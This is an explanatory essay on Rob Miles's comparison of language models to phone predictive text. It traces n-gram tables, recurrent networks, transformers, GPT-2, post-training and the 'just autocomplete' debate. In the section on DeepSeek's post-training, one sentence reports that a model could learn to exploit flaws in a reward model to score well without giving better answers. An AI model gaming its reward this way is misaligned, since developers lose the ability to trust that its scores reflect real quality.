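# Rob Miles's comparison of language models to a phone's predictive text

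## What Miles said about phone keyboards in 2019

Language models are the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People often explain them by comparing them to a phone keyboard, which uses the words so far to suggest the next one. On this explanation, a chatbot does much the same with a far larger model trained on far more text. Rob Miles, who explains AI safety to the public, used phones to introduce language models in a June 2019 video for the YouTube channel Computerphile, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Critics have since used the comparison to argue that chatbots are "just autocomplete" and therefore cannot understand or reason. Whether that follows depends on what a system has to learn before it can predict the next word well, which Miles discussed in a follow-up video.

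### The video and the phones

Brapodd's *AI safety and solutions with Robert Miles* describes Miles as a science communicator who concentrates on AI safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. He has his own YouTube channel and a podcast that presents summaries of the week's research. Computerphile is a channel about computing in general, with ties to the computer science department at the University of Nottingham and a sister channel about mathematics, Numberphile. TheTVDB's *AI Language Models & Transformers* (2020), a catalogue entry for the video, dates it to 26 June 2019 and lists its length as 20 minutes. Miles later said that he had made it as preparation for a video about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, had announced that February.

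A language model, in the technical sense, is a system that assigns probabilities to sequences of words, and so to what may come next after any given beginning. Summify's *AI Language Models & Transformers*, a machine-made summary of the video, starts with that definition and lists uses for language models besides writing. For instance, a program that reads text from photographs can use the probabilities to choose between "form" and "farm" when a letter is smudged. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. According to Google's *Introduction to Large Language Models*, it can be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Whole words are easier to follow, so each word here counts as one token.

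To generate text, a program repeatedly uses the model to predict the next token, picks one, and adds it to the text. For example, with made-up numbers, the model might follow "The capital of" by giving "France" a probability of 0.06 and "Finland" 0.04, and spreading the rest over thousands of other words. The program draws "Finland" at random, and the model runs again on "The capital of Finland". This time "is" might get 0.7. The program adds it and runs the model on all five words, "Helsinki" gets most of the probability, and the program adds it to complete the sentence. A program that always took the most probable word would write the same thing every time it was given the same input. Boing Boing's *Computerphile explains the fascinating AI storyteller, GPT-2* (2019) pointed out that GPT-2 returned a different response each time to the same input. The responses differed because the words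 were drawn at random.

Anyone who keeps tapping a phone's suggestions runs this loop by hand. The keyboard predicts, the person picks a suggestion, and the message box holds the growing sentence. The best written evidence that this happened in the video comes from viewers' comments. Under Computerphile's *AI Language Models & Transformers* (2019), one viewer called "volunteering your phones for demonstrating text prediction" a very bold move. Another reported watching the video "on the phone screen on the phone screen on the phone screen", repeating the phrase many more times, evidently because the suggestions had got stuck. A third was disappointed that nobody seemed to have quoted the line. Another comment starts as a covering letter for a job and then keeps returning to "the project management project", which looks like a viewer's own attempt at writing with predictive text.

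A keyboard could get stuck in a loop if it used only the last three words and the user always took the top suggestion, because the same three words would always produce the same fourth. Suppose "screen" comes after "on the phone", and "on" comes after "the phone screen". Two taps later the last three words are "on the phone" again, and the sequence repeats. The number of three-word combinations is finite, so a keyboard like this must eventually loop, whatever sentence it starts from. Picking a word at random could break the loop. Real keyboards are more elaborate, but the basic idea is close to this. In a 2017 radio interview on KCUR, Ben Medlock, a co-founder of the keyboard maker SwiftKey, described counting the words that had followed "I love" and offering the top three.

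It is harder to tell what Miles wanted the phones to show. He may have used them as a simple version of GPT-2, since both can write by the same loop, or as an example of what older models get wrong. The comments preserve the joke but not the explanation, and the Summify summary doesn't mention phones. The circumstantial evidence leans towards the second reading. The summary begins with short-sighted models that produce repetitive or nonsensical output and moves on to better ones, and a phone stuck on one phrase fits well at the start of that progression. In the follow-up video, Miles also told viewers that, having talked about the trouble language models have with long-range connections, they could now see how impressive GPT-2's writing was. A phone that produces incoherent text makes a good contrast. But viewers who had just watched the loop run on a phone would also recognise it when Miles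 described GPT-2 at work, so he may well have meant both.

There is no good reason to credit Miles with the phrase "scaled up" as a description of how chatbots relate to predictive text. Similar wording comes from Potter, who in *AI, Myth and Metaphor* called GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, "a massively scaled-up version" of the function on phones.

### From word counts to transformers

A Markov model, or n-gram model, is a language model that predicts the next word from counts of what followed the last one or few words. Aalto University's *Markov chains and n-gram models*, from an online course, uses an 18-word training text of three sentences, which name Helsinki, Stockholm and Oslo as the capitals of Finland, Sweden and Norway. "The" appears three times, so its probability with no context is 3/18, or about 0.17.

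When the model uses one previous word, "The" always leads to "capital", and "capital" to "of". After "of", each of the three countries has a one-in-three chance, and every country leads to "is". The model then chooses the city using only the word "is", which is followed once by each city in the training text. So it picks Helsinki, Stockholm or Oslo with equal probability, whichever country it has just written, and on average two out of three of its sentences are false. *Markov language models*, an online demonstration of the technique, describes such output as "locally plausible but globally incoherent". In "The capital of Finland is Oslo", every pair of neighbouring words appears in the training text. The country was never available to the model when it chose the city, so it is not quite accurate to say, as people do, that a Markov model forgets.

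The model can avoid this mistake by looking up the previous two words instead of one, because "Finland is" leads only to "Helsinki". But if the sentence starts "The capital of Finland today is", the model has to look up "today is", for which it has no counts. Each extra word also multiplies the size of the table. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses 50,000 words as a rough vocabulary size. At that size, a table for *k* previous words has 50,000 to the power *k* rows, which is 50,000 for one word, 2.5 billion for two and 125 trillion for three. Each row needs a count for every word that might come next.

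No body of text can fill such a table. GPT-2's training text was about 40 gigabytes, or a little under seven billion words at six characters a word, so it would fill fewer than one in 18,000 rows of the three-word table. Many of the empty rows are gibberish that nobody will ever type ("of of the"), but many others are ordinary phrases that happen not to appear in the text. Google calls this problem sparsity. Even three words is very little context, since the relevant fact may be several paragraphs back.

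Recurrent neural networks replaced the table. A neural network computes its predictions using many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes gradually until the predictions improve. A recurrent network processes text one word at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every word. In the sentence about Finland, the update at "Finland" can leave a trace that can still be in the state when the network reaches "is", whether or not "today" comes in between. In *How do ‘Large Language Models’ work?*, Knott dates an early network for word sequences to 1991 and credits it to the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman. Because the state stays the same size for ten words or a thousand, new material crowds out old. A later variety, the long short-term memory network, added gates that control what the state stores, discards and passes on. According to Summify,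 these networks handled long texts better but still had trouble with very distant connections.

Attention lets a network weigh earlier parts of the text when it predicts. A plain recurrent network has one running summary, but a network with attention can go back to the individual words. Ji, Li and Gui, in *Attention, Transformers, and Large Language Models*, show why this is needed with the word "bank". In "I swam across the river to get to the other bank", "swam" and "river" settle the meaning. In their companion sentence, about a trip to get cash, other words do. The usual method is to compute a score *s* for each word, divide each e^*s* by the sum of them all to get weights that add up to one, and then take a weighted average of the lists of numbers that represent the words. If "river" scores 3 and the nine other words before "bank" score 0, "river" gets about 69 per cent of the weight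 and the others between 3 and 4 per cent each. A word five hundred places back can get as much weight as a neighbour. Ji and colleagues explain that the weights in a standard network stay fixed after training, whereas attention weights depend on the sentence. People can also inspect attention weights. The video apparently included a captioning system that had described a picture wrongly, and a map of its attention showed that the weight was on a man's arms and not on a mug, an example one viewer fondly remembered as "Arnold's biceps".

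The transformer is the attention-based neural network design behind GPT-2 and later large language models. Google researchers introduced it in the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need". As 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* explains, most earlier language models processed text one word at a time, while a transformer processes the whole stretch in parallel. This helps most in training, because engineers can train the network on predictions at every position in a passage at once, which suits modern chips. The model still writes one token at a time, through the loop. One viewer complained that the end of the video conflated attention with transformers, when recurrent networks had used attention earlier. The viewer is right about the history, as Knott's timeline dates an attention network by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio to 2015. The transformer was new in dropping the recurrent part altogether, and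 the time this saved let engineers train much bigger models on much more text.

### "Unicorn AI"

GPT-2 was one of those bigger models. In the follow-up, "Unicorn AI", Miles called its architecture "not especially novel", according to the captions on VoiceTube, a site for language learners. OpenAI had noticed that transformers kept getting better with more data and more size, so it built a very large one. According to Wikipedia's *GPT-2*, the model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on eight million web pages, each about ten times the figure for GPT-1. The pages came from Reddit links that had received a few votes, a simple sign that someone had found them worth reading. OpenAI at first withheld the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology".

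Miles was more interested in a training step that OpenAI had skipped. Researchers usually pretrained a model to predict the next token in a large body of general text, then trained it further on examples of one task, such as answering questions. OpenAI tried its model on the standard tests for such tasks without that further training, and Miles reported that it performed "surprisingly well".

The sample that gave the video its name began with two human-written sentences about scientists finding a herd of unicorns that spoke perfect English in a remote valley in the Andes. To get the rest, Miles said, you give the model this opening and ask "What's the next word and what's the word after that", and so on.

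The continuation soon introduces a Dr Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz, and Miles explains each part of the phrase. News reports of a discovery tend to bring in a scientist around the third paragraph, so "Dr" is a likely word there. The Andes make a Spanish name likely, and the unicorns make a biologist likely. Reports usually add where the scientist works, universities are often named after cities, and La Paz is a city in the Andes. After that the text calls him "Pérez", as newspapers do. Six paragraphs in, it returns to the unicorns' English, last mentioned in the opening. A three-word table could not have used the mention of the Andes to choose the doctor's name, because it came too many words earlier. Miles began to say that GPT-2 had remembered these things and then corrected himself: "It's paid attention to them across that distance."

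The story has lapses. The unicorns have four horns, and a passage towards the end mentions a DNA test for descent from a lost alien race, which Miles found "a little bit unhinged". OpenAI had also chosen this sample for publication, so it is weak evidence of GPT-2's usual output. An archived version of Wikipedia's *GPT-2* warns that the model's longer passages can become "repetitive or nonsensical", a fault it shared with phones' predictive text.

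Miles then said that all GPT-2 knows is "statistical relationships between words". This seems to conflict with his other remark, that GPT-2 appears to us to know where the Andes are and what names and cities belong there because a really good language model has to "implicitly encode information about the world". People use language to talk about the world, he argued, so knowing what is likely to come next "requires actual real world understanding".

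The remarks about statistics and about the world are compatible. The first concerns where the information came from, since GPT-2 was trained only on text, to predict more text. The second concerns what a network has to contain to do that task well. In the three sentences about capitals, "Helsinki" follows "Finland is". This is a statistical relationship between words, and because the sentences are true, it is also a fact about Finland. A table that includes this relationship predicts better than one that lacks it, and nobody had to add geography separately. With eight million pages instead of three sentences, the relationships between "Andes", "Pérez" and "La Paz" can reflect a good deal about Bolivia.

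It is less clear how much this proves. Training rewards a network for matching what people write, true or not, and "University of La Paz" would have been a good guess whether or not a university of that name existed. "Encode" is also a much weaker word than "understanding". The little table encodes the capital of Finland, but hardly anyone would say that it understands anything. Miles moved from one word to the other within a few sentences and offered no test for distinguishing encoding from understanding. The unicorn story cannot serve as that test, because a network that had learned only which names and cities appear near the word "Andes" could have written the same line about Dr Pérez as a network with something more like a map.

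## What phone keyboards and chatbots share, and where they differ

The comparison gets the basic calculation right. A keyboard's model and a chatbot's model both estimate P(next token | text so far), the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a longer passage. If "Finland" has a probability of 0.04 after "The capital of", and "is" has a probability of 0.7 after "The capital of Finland", then "Finland is" has a probability of 0.028 after "The capital of". Both models can also generate text, using the loop that people in Miles's video ran by hand. *Probability models for sequences*, a set of University of Cambridge lecture slides whose subtitle calls ChatGPT "just another probability model", treats Markov models, recurrent networks and transformers as versions of the same kind of model, which differ in how they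 turn the earlier text into probabilities.

### Keyboards since 2018

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, used to get its suggestions from a table of 1.25 million word sequences, each up to five words long. It looked for the longest stored sequence that matched the end of the message and offered the words that most often came next. The table had to be small because people expect a keyboard to respond within about 20 milliseconds, even on a cheap phone, without draining the battery.

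*Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018), a paper from Google, tested a small recurrent network instead. It had a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 1.4 million parameters, and took up 1.4 megabytes. "Federated" means that the training happened on people's phones, in this case about 1.5 million of them. Each phone calculated how the parameters should change to fit its owner's typing, then sent Google the changes but not the typing. On a test set of logged text, the network's top suggestion was the word the person typed 16.4 per cent of the time, against 13.0 per cent for the table. With three suggestions, the figures were 27.0 and 22.1 per cent. Even the network usually failed to offer the right word, although nobody could guess every word of a stranger's message.

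The phones in Miles's video could have used either an n-gram table or a neural network. *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019), published a few months after the video, still used keyboard tables of up to 1.5 million sequences. *Two Models are Better than One* (2022) extracted Gboard's model from the app and found a recurrent network with a 9,502-word dictionary.

Apple went further in June 2023, when it announced that a transformer would help with word prediction on the iPhone (Fortune, 2023). Jack Cook looked for the model in a test version of Apple's Mac software, which had the same feature. Cook's *A look at Apple’s new Transformer-powered predictive text model* (2023) describes a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens, including 100 emojis, and a network of about 34 million parameters. The network has six stacked processing blocks, compared with 48 in the largest GPT-2. Many of the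 network's layers have "gpt2" in their names. Cook inferred all this from file names and layer sizes, so the details are estimates. But the number of tokens matched the size of the network's output layer, as it should in a model that predicts the next token.

Miles's comparison therefore became more literal after he made it. By 2023 Apple's keyboard apparently shared GPT-2's design as well as its task.

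Apple's predictive text model was less fluent than GPT-2. Cook typed "Today", accepted the top suggestion every time, and got "Today is the day of the day and the day of the week", followed by more of the same. The largest GPT-2 continued from "Today" with a plausible news report about a Justice Department lawsuit against the city of Chicago. Cook attributed the difference to GPT-2's extra parameters. The extra parameters must have helped, but Cook couldn't establish what text Apple had used for training. A model trained on messages would probably continue "Today" differently from one trained on web pages, regardless of size.

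### A bigger table or a bigger network

GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, about 44 times as many as Apple's keyboard model, and GPT-3 has 175 billion, about 5,100 times as many. Phones can now run models larger than GPT-2. Apple (2024) described an on-device model, separate from the keyboard model, with about 3 billion parameters. The phrase "scaled up" doesn't specify what is being enlarged, and a bigger table of counts is very different from a bigger neural network.

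In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) predict text by counting sequences of any length. They calculated that an ordinary table of five-token sequences from 1.4 trillion tokens of text would fill 28 terabytes, and tables of longer sequences quickly become too large to build, as in the 50,000-word vocabulary example. So they kept the text itself, with a sorted index that lets a program find every occurrence of a phrase. To make a prediction, the program finds the longest stretch at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the training text, and counts what followed it there.

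With 360 billion tokens of training text, this program gave the correct next token more than half the probability in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for a five-token model. Its counts even improved the predictions of Llama 2, a neural model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, closing about 12 per cent of the remaining gap to perfect prediction on a standard measure. But the typical match was only six tokens long, because most passages become unique after a few words, even in a collection that size. The program was good at completing long words and stock phrases but not very good at recalling facts. When the researchers tried using it to help write text, it sometimes suggested completely irrelevant tokens, which took the text off topic.

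A network can do better than a table because it shares what it learns across contexts. In a table, "the ferry to Turku leaves at" and "the train to Tampere leaves at" have separate rows, so a thousand sentences about trains to Tampere don't improve predictions about the ferry. A network represents each word as a list of numbers (96 of them in Gboard's case) and runs every sentence through the same parameters. Training on sentences about trains changes parameters that also process sentences about ferries, so the network can predict a time of day after a phrase that wasn't in its training data.

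Gboard's table and network were roughly similar in size, with 1.25 million sequences in the table and 1.4 million parameters in the network. The network did better, even though its vocabulary was one-sixteenth the size of the table's and it lacked the table's extra data on each user's contacts and typing history. A stored sequence and a parameter aren't quite the same unit, but size alone can't explain the network's advantage.

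"Scaled up" is a fair description for neural networks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3 as using GPT-2's approach with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training.

### More text, and more kinds of text

The sentences Google logged to train Gboard averaged 4.1 words, and 60 per cent came from chat apps. Such narrow data is useful for a keyboard. The Pudding's *How Algorithms Know What You'll Type Next* built simple predictors from celebrities' tweets and found that each person's own tweets were usually the best guide to what that person would write.

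GPT-2 needed longer and more varied text than short chat messages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) argued that varied web pages contain "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks". A page might give a French phrase and then its English translation, or a long article and then a summary. To predict the second part from the first, a model has to do some translating or summarising. Four-word chat messages contain far fewer such examples.

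A long context also lets the user set the task. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, enough for between ten and a hundred worked examples. Brown and colleagues found that it got 64.3 per cent of a set of trivia questions right with no examples and 71.2 per cent with several. The examples changed the "text so far" but not the model's parameters. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has room for a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). That is nearly 500 times as many as GPT-3.

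### Training after pretraining

A model learns to predict text in a stage called pretraining, and after this stage alone it continues documents. Given "What is the capital of Finland?", it may well answer, but it may also write another question, as a quiz would. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, describe a partial fix, which is to write the start of a script in which a user talks to a helpful assistant and have the model fill in the assistant's lines. But they note that completing random internet text is a "very different" goal from being a good assistant. Developers use post-training to train the model toward the second goal.

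Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied post-training to GPT-3 at OpenAI, beginning with instruction tuning. A team of 40 contractors wrote good responses to requests, and the model trained on about 13,000 prompts paired with such responses. It was still learning to predict the next token, but now in answers that people had written for its training.

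The researchers next trained the model on human preferences. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Then the language model wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Learning from scores like this is called reinforcement learning.

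The contractors who supplied training data preferred a post-trained model of 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. They judged how well the models followed requests, not how much the models knew. Other contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. Even so, the result is evidence against explaining chatbots by size alone.

A program can check some answers without a human judge, by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning on such checkable answers is now common, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an unusually clean example, R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to this kind of reinforcement learning.

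R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. Suppose four were right and scored 1, and the other twelve scored 0 (leaving out a separate reward for correct formatting). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The training method subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the right answers about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from the correctness reward on that question. The method therefore depends on pretraining to produce a model that is sometimes right.

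R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek then built the full R1 model with further training stages, including preference training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, explains that DeepSeek added the preference rewards late, once the model's reasoning was well established. DeepSeek used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because with more steps the model could learn to score well by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

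### Why the output stops being a forecast

In pretraining, each possible next token has a correct probability. If seven in a hundred texts that start a certain way continue with "unfortunately", the model does best by giving that word 7 per cent. Training on a reward removes that target, so if answers that begin with "unfortunately" score badly, training pushes the word's probability towards zero, however often people write it. The model still produces a probability for every token, but that probability now describes how likely the model is to choose the token rather than how often it would appear on the internet.

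In *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), Li, Shi and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo before and after preference training. The preference-trained versions were worse at predicting web pages, scientific papers, news stories and even chat data of the kind used to train assistants. Further training on the same kinds of text did not restore the lost ability. When the preference-trained models continued their own writing, the most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the originals. The preference-trained models' answers to the same question also tended to share whole phrases. In a typical set of a hundred answers, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about 60.

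These are older models, and the size of the effect may differ in newer ones. In a more vivid example, R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning, which would be unlikely on a typical web page. DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the model slightly less accurate.

A chatbot could still be described as forecasting what the assistant in Sanderson and Sun's script would say next. This description fits instruction tuning reasonably well, because people wrote the assistant's lines. It fits less well after reinforcement learning, where rewards help determine what the assistant says and there is no existing script to check the forecast against. The rest of the Cambridge slides' subtitle describes ChatGPT as "trained mostly by likelihood maximization", meaning training that makes existing text as probable as possible. The word "mostly"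 leaves room for post-training with rewards.

Current models still go through both stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and text written by other models, followed by post-training to make the model an assistant that behaves in line with a set of written values.

### Reasoning steps and tools

R1-Zero also learned to write much more before it answered, eventually producing hundreds or thousands of tokens in which it tried approaches, checked them and started again. DeepSeek had given it no worked examples to copy at this stage. The extra text helps because the generation loop feeds it back into the model. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then predict the total with both results in its input. A reasoning model can use most of its words as rough work, whereas every word on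 a phone keyboard goes straight into the message.

Tools bring in text from outside the loop. The model writes a request, such as an instruction to run some code, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text so far. If the code fails, the model's next tokens depend on a real error message rather than a guess about what the code would do. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model, released in late 2026, that tests its own software as it works, continues for days, and coordinates hundreds or even more than a thousand other AI agents. Each agent still writes one token at a time, but much of what it reads before choosing the next one may be test results or reports from other agents.

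## How an explanation became the "just autocomplete" argument

There is no good evidence that Miles's video made the comparison popular. On 5 July 2019, nine days after the video with the phones came out, Boing Boing shared a Computerphile video of Miles explaining GPT-2, but its post doesn't mention phones or predictive text. The comparison was also easy to think of, since anyone with a smartphone already had a language model on it. Two years before the video, SwiftKey's co-founder explained next-word prediction on the radio, although only to describe how a keyboard works.

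### Explaining with autocomplete

In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared, The Ringer published part of a podcast conversation about GPT-3 between Derek Thompson and Steven Johnson, who had written about the model for *The New York Times Magazine*. Johnson compared GPT-3 to Gmail's autocomplete. Thompson gave an example, "It was great to see you last", which Gmail would finish with "night", and Johnson agreed: "It's the same idea." Neither meant this as a criticism. Thompson then said that GPT-3 could also summarise books and write whole essays, and Johnson found it "mind-blowing" that all this came from next-word prediction.

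Teachers use the comparison too. In *Language models in the Age of AI*, Causon asks students to write a message on their phones using only the suggested words, then to type "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" and see whether the phone offers "dog". The exercise is close to what happened in Miles's video, but Causon credits a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing*, and starts from statistical models dating back to the 1980s. Causon also tells students that the comparison has limits, since nobody would expect to hold a conversation with a keyboard, even though "the underlying principle is similar".

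By 2024, reporters could mention next-word prediction in passing. *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information* (2024), an Associated Press story about a poll, used next-word prediction to explain why chatbots can respond to almost anything and why they make mistakes.

Most American adults do not think of chatbots as predicting the next word. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed an August 2025 poll of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, which asked what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question. Only 28 per cent chose "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". The most popular answer, at 45 per cent, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21 per cent thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent that a person in the background writes each reply.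 Regular users were no more likely to choose next-word prediction, at 27 per cent.

Mishra worries that people who imagine a database will trust the answers too much, which is a good reason to keep comparing chatbots to autocomplete. Someone who has watched a phone suggest the wrong word will be less surprised when a chatbot invents a fact. About half the people in the poll didn't know that chatbots make things up. The database answer is less wrong than it used to be, though, because many chatbots can now search the web before they reply.

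### From "it predicts words" to "it only predicts words"

The dismissive versions add a modifier, as in "glorified autocomplete", "spicy autocomplete" or "autocomplete on steroids", or often just the word "just". Wengrow's *LLM Foundation #1*, an introduction to ChatGPT, moves from explaining to dismissing within a few paragraphs. Wengrow typed "Mary had a little" into a phone, which suggested "bit", "more" and "too", while ChatGPT completed the rhyme with "lamb". Wengrow attributes the difference to ChatGPT being trained on far more text, which gives it better statistics on which word comes next.

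Wengrow concludes from this that ChatGPT is "just an autocomplete machine", and that if someone simply asks it for a fantasy novel, it will write the average of all the novels in the genre, with no breakthrough ideas. But predicting words doesn't involve averaging them. There is no average of "lamb" and "too", so the program has to pick one. ChatGPT's fiction may well be bland, but post-training is probably part of the reason, since Li and Shi's team found that preference training made models' answers more alike.

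Others have drawn broader conclusions. Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* (2023), an article about AI in search engines, quoted an interviewee, Auchincloss, who called AI "a misnomer" because it is "not intelligent" and "can't reason about the world". Auchincloss's reason was that it is "a word prediction algorithm".

People have kept describing language models as autocomplete through several generations of models. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) collects examples from research papers and public debate, including descriptions of language models as "statistical auto-complete". Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, which was online by February 2026, responds to a more careful version of the argument. The journalist Kelsey Piper had pointed out that post-training makes chatbots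 more than next-token predictors, and commenters replied that it only adds layers to a machine that still basically runs on next-token prediction.

People can describe a model this way without having a low opinion of it. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan as a leading example of the "just" view. Shanahan calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about language models, but he then adds that it is noteworthy that this is enough "for solving previously unseen reasoning problems". Auchincloss took the same fact as proof that language models can't reason.

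### The missing premise

Written out in full, the "just autocomplete" argument goes like this:

1. A chatbot predicts the next token.
2. A phone keyboard also predicts the next token.
3. A phone keyboard does not understand or reason.
4. So a chatbot does not understand or reason either.

The conclusion doesn't follow. A bicycle and a lorry both have wheels, but only the lorry can carry ten tonnes. The argument needs a further premise, that systems with the same task must work the same way inside, and people who make the argument rarely state it.

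That premise is hard to believe once it is stated openly. Suppose one program answers questions like 17 × 24 from a stored list of every product of two whole numbers below 1,000, while another does the multiplication. Both give the same answers to the million questions the list covers, but only the second can answer 1,700 × 24. Keyboards themselves are a counterexample. Gboard's table of word sequences and the neural network that Google tested against it had the same job but did it in quite different ways.

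Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this kind of mistake the "Redescription Fallacy". Someone describes a system in simple, unflattering terms, such as statistical calculations or next-token predictions, and concludes that it can't have some mental ability. They compare this to concluding that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers hitting strings. A brain is likewise a collection of firing neurons. Millière and Buckner accept that such an argument could work if it came with evidence that a system of the kind described can't have the ability in question, but the description alone isn't that evidence.

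Grzankowski and colleagues ask why an explanation of a language model should stop at next-token prediction. A language model is also "just" doing arithmetic, yet nobody concludes that it has nothing to do with words. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain why only the baseball model can answer a question about who pitched well in the 1970s. Explaining that requires looking at what each model has learned.

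They also argue that post-training changes what a model is for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers added colours and moulds. WD-40 is still "just a water displacer" in their view, no matter how many people use it as a lubricant, because the company has apparently never redesigned the basic product for that job. A chatbot is more like Play-Doh, since developers keep adjusting it to answer questions well. This is a reasonable point about what chatbots are for, but it doesn't settle whether they understand anything, because a product can gain a new purpose without gaining understanding.

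Hussain and colleagues apply the same argument to people. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, so by the same logic humans are "just next-child producers" and can't think. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar comparison with the brain, which on some accounts learns by predicting its next sensory input. These analogies are good arguments against the assumption that a simple goal can only produce a simple system, but they can't show that predicting text produced a sophisticated one. Hussain and colleagues concede that the world in which humans evolved may have been a richer source of learning than online text.

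A more thoughtful sceptic might say that a language model is really a gigantic list of stored answers. Philosophers call such a machine "Blockhead", after Ned Block, who imagined it in 1981. Its programmers have written a good reply to everything anyone could say to it, and it only has to find the right one. Most philosophers agree that Blockhead wouldn't be intelligent, however well it talked. In *I Had A Dream*, Aaronson has a fellow computer scientist argue that a bigger table of answers is only "more slop", even with the entire internet in it, and then treat a neural network that predicts the next token as more of the same.

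In reply, Aaronson starts to bring up the number of possible questions, which is too large for a table of answers or a table of word counts to cover. A model that gives sensible replies to new questions must therefore be doing something other than looking up answers at least some of the time. But models also memorise, and Millière and Buckner mention lawsuits over long passages that chatbots reproduced word for word. They suggest treating Blockhead as the default explanation until evidence rules it out. This seems right, and it means looking at how a model arrives at its answers, because neither the quality of the conversation nor the training task is enough to rule Blockhead out.

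### The octopus

Some sceptics do offer a reason why learning to predict text can't lead to understanding. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which links form to something outside language. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding is working out *i* from *e*. When someone says "Open the window!", *e* is the sentence and *i* concerns an actual window. A model trained only on text gets *e* but never *i*, however much text it sees, so on their account it can't learn how the two are related.

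Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, so it replies with something B often said in similar exchanges, "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied with this, but only by assuming that whoever wrote it meant something. Finally a bear attacks, and A, who has only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus can't help.

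Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, which produced advice to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. Four completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other turned into a story without giving a number. They wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

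That prediction failed almost immediately. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, the blogger Gwern Branwen tried the same prompts on GPT-3 and it got the arithmetic right. With some coaxing, it also produced sensible advice about the bear. GPT-3 was then a pure language model with no post-training.

GPT-2's wrong answers were never very good evidence. *To Dissect an Octopus* points out that GPT-2's job was to continue web text, not to be correct. In one of its continuations, a character says "seven", and characters in stories do get sums wrong. BERT, another language model of the period, completed "A robin is not a" with "robin". People seldom write down what a robin isn't, so training did little to teach BERT how such sentences end, and its mistake is weak evidence of ignorance.

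The essay also defends Bender and Koller. They meant the octopus to illustrate what is missing from the training data, so a model that passes one of their examples doesn't refute them. They claim only that the octopus would fail some sufficiently sensitive test. But a claim like this can survive almost any result. At a 2015 symposium, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to propose a test of common sense for machines called the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), what it would mean if a statistical system passed. Morgenstern replied that "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was". Systems later scored over 90 per cent, and researchers did find flaws that made the test easier than intended, so Morgenstern had a point. But as the essay says, someone who always answers this way has stopped taking evidence into account.

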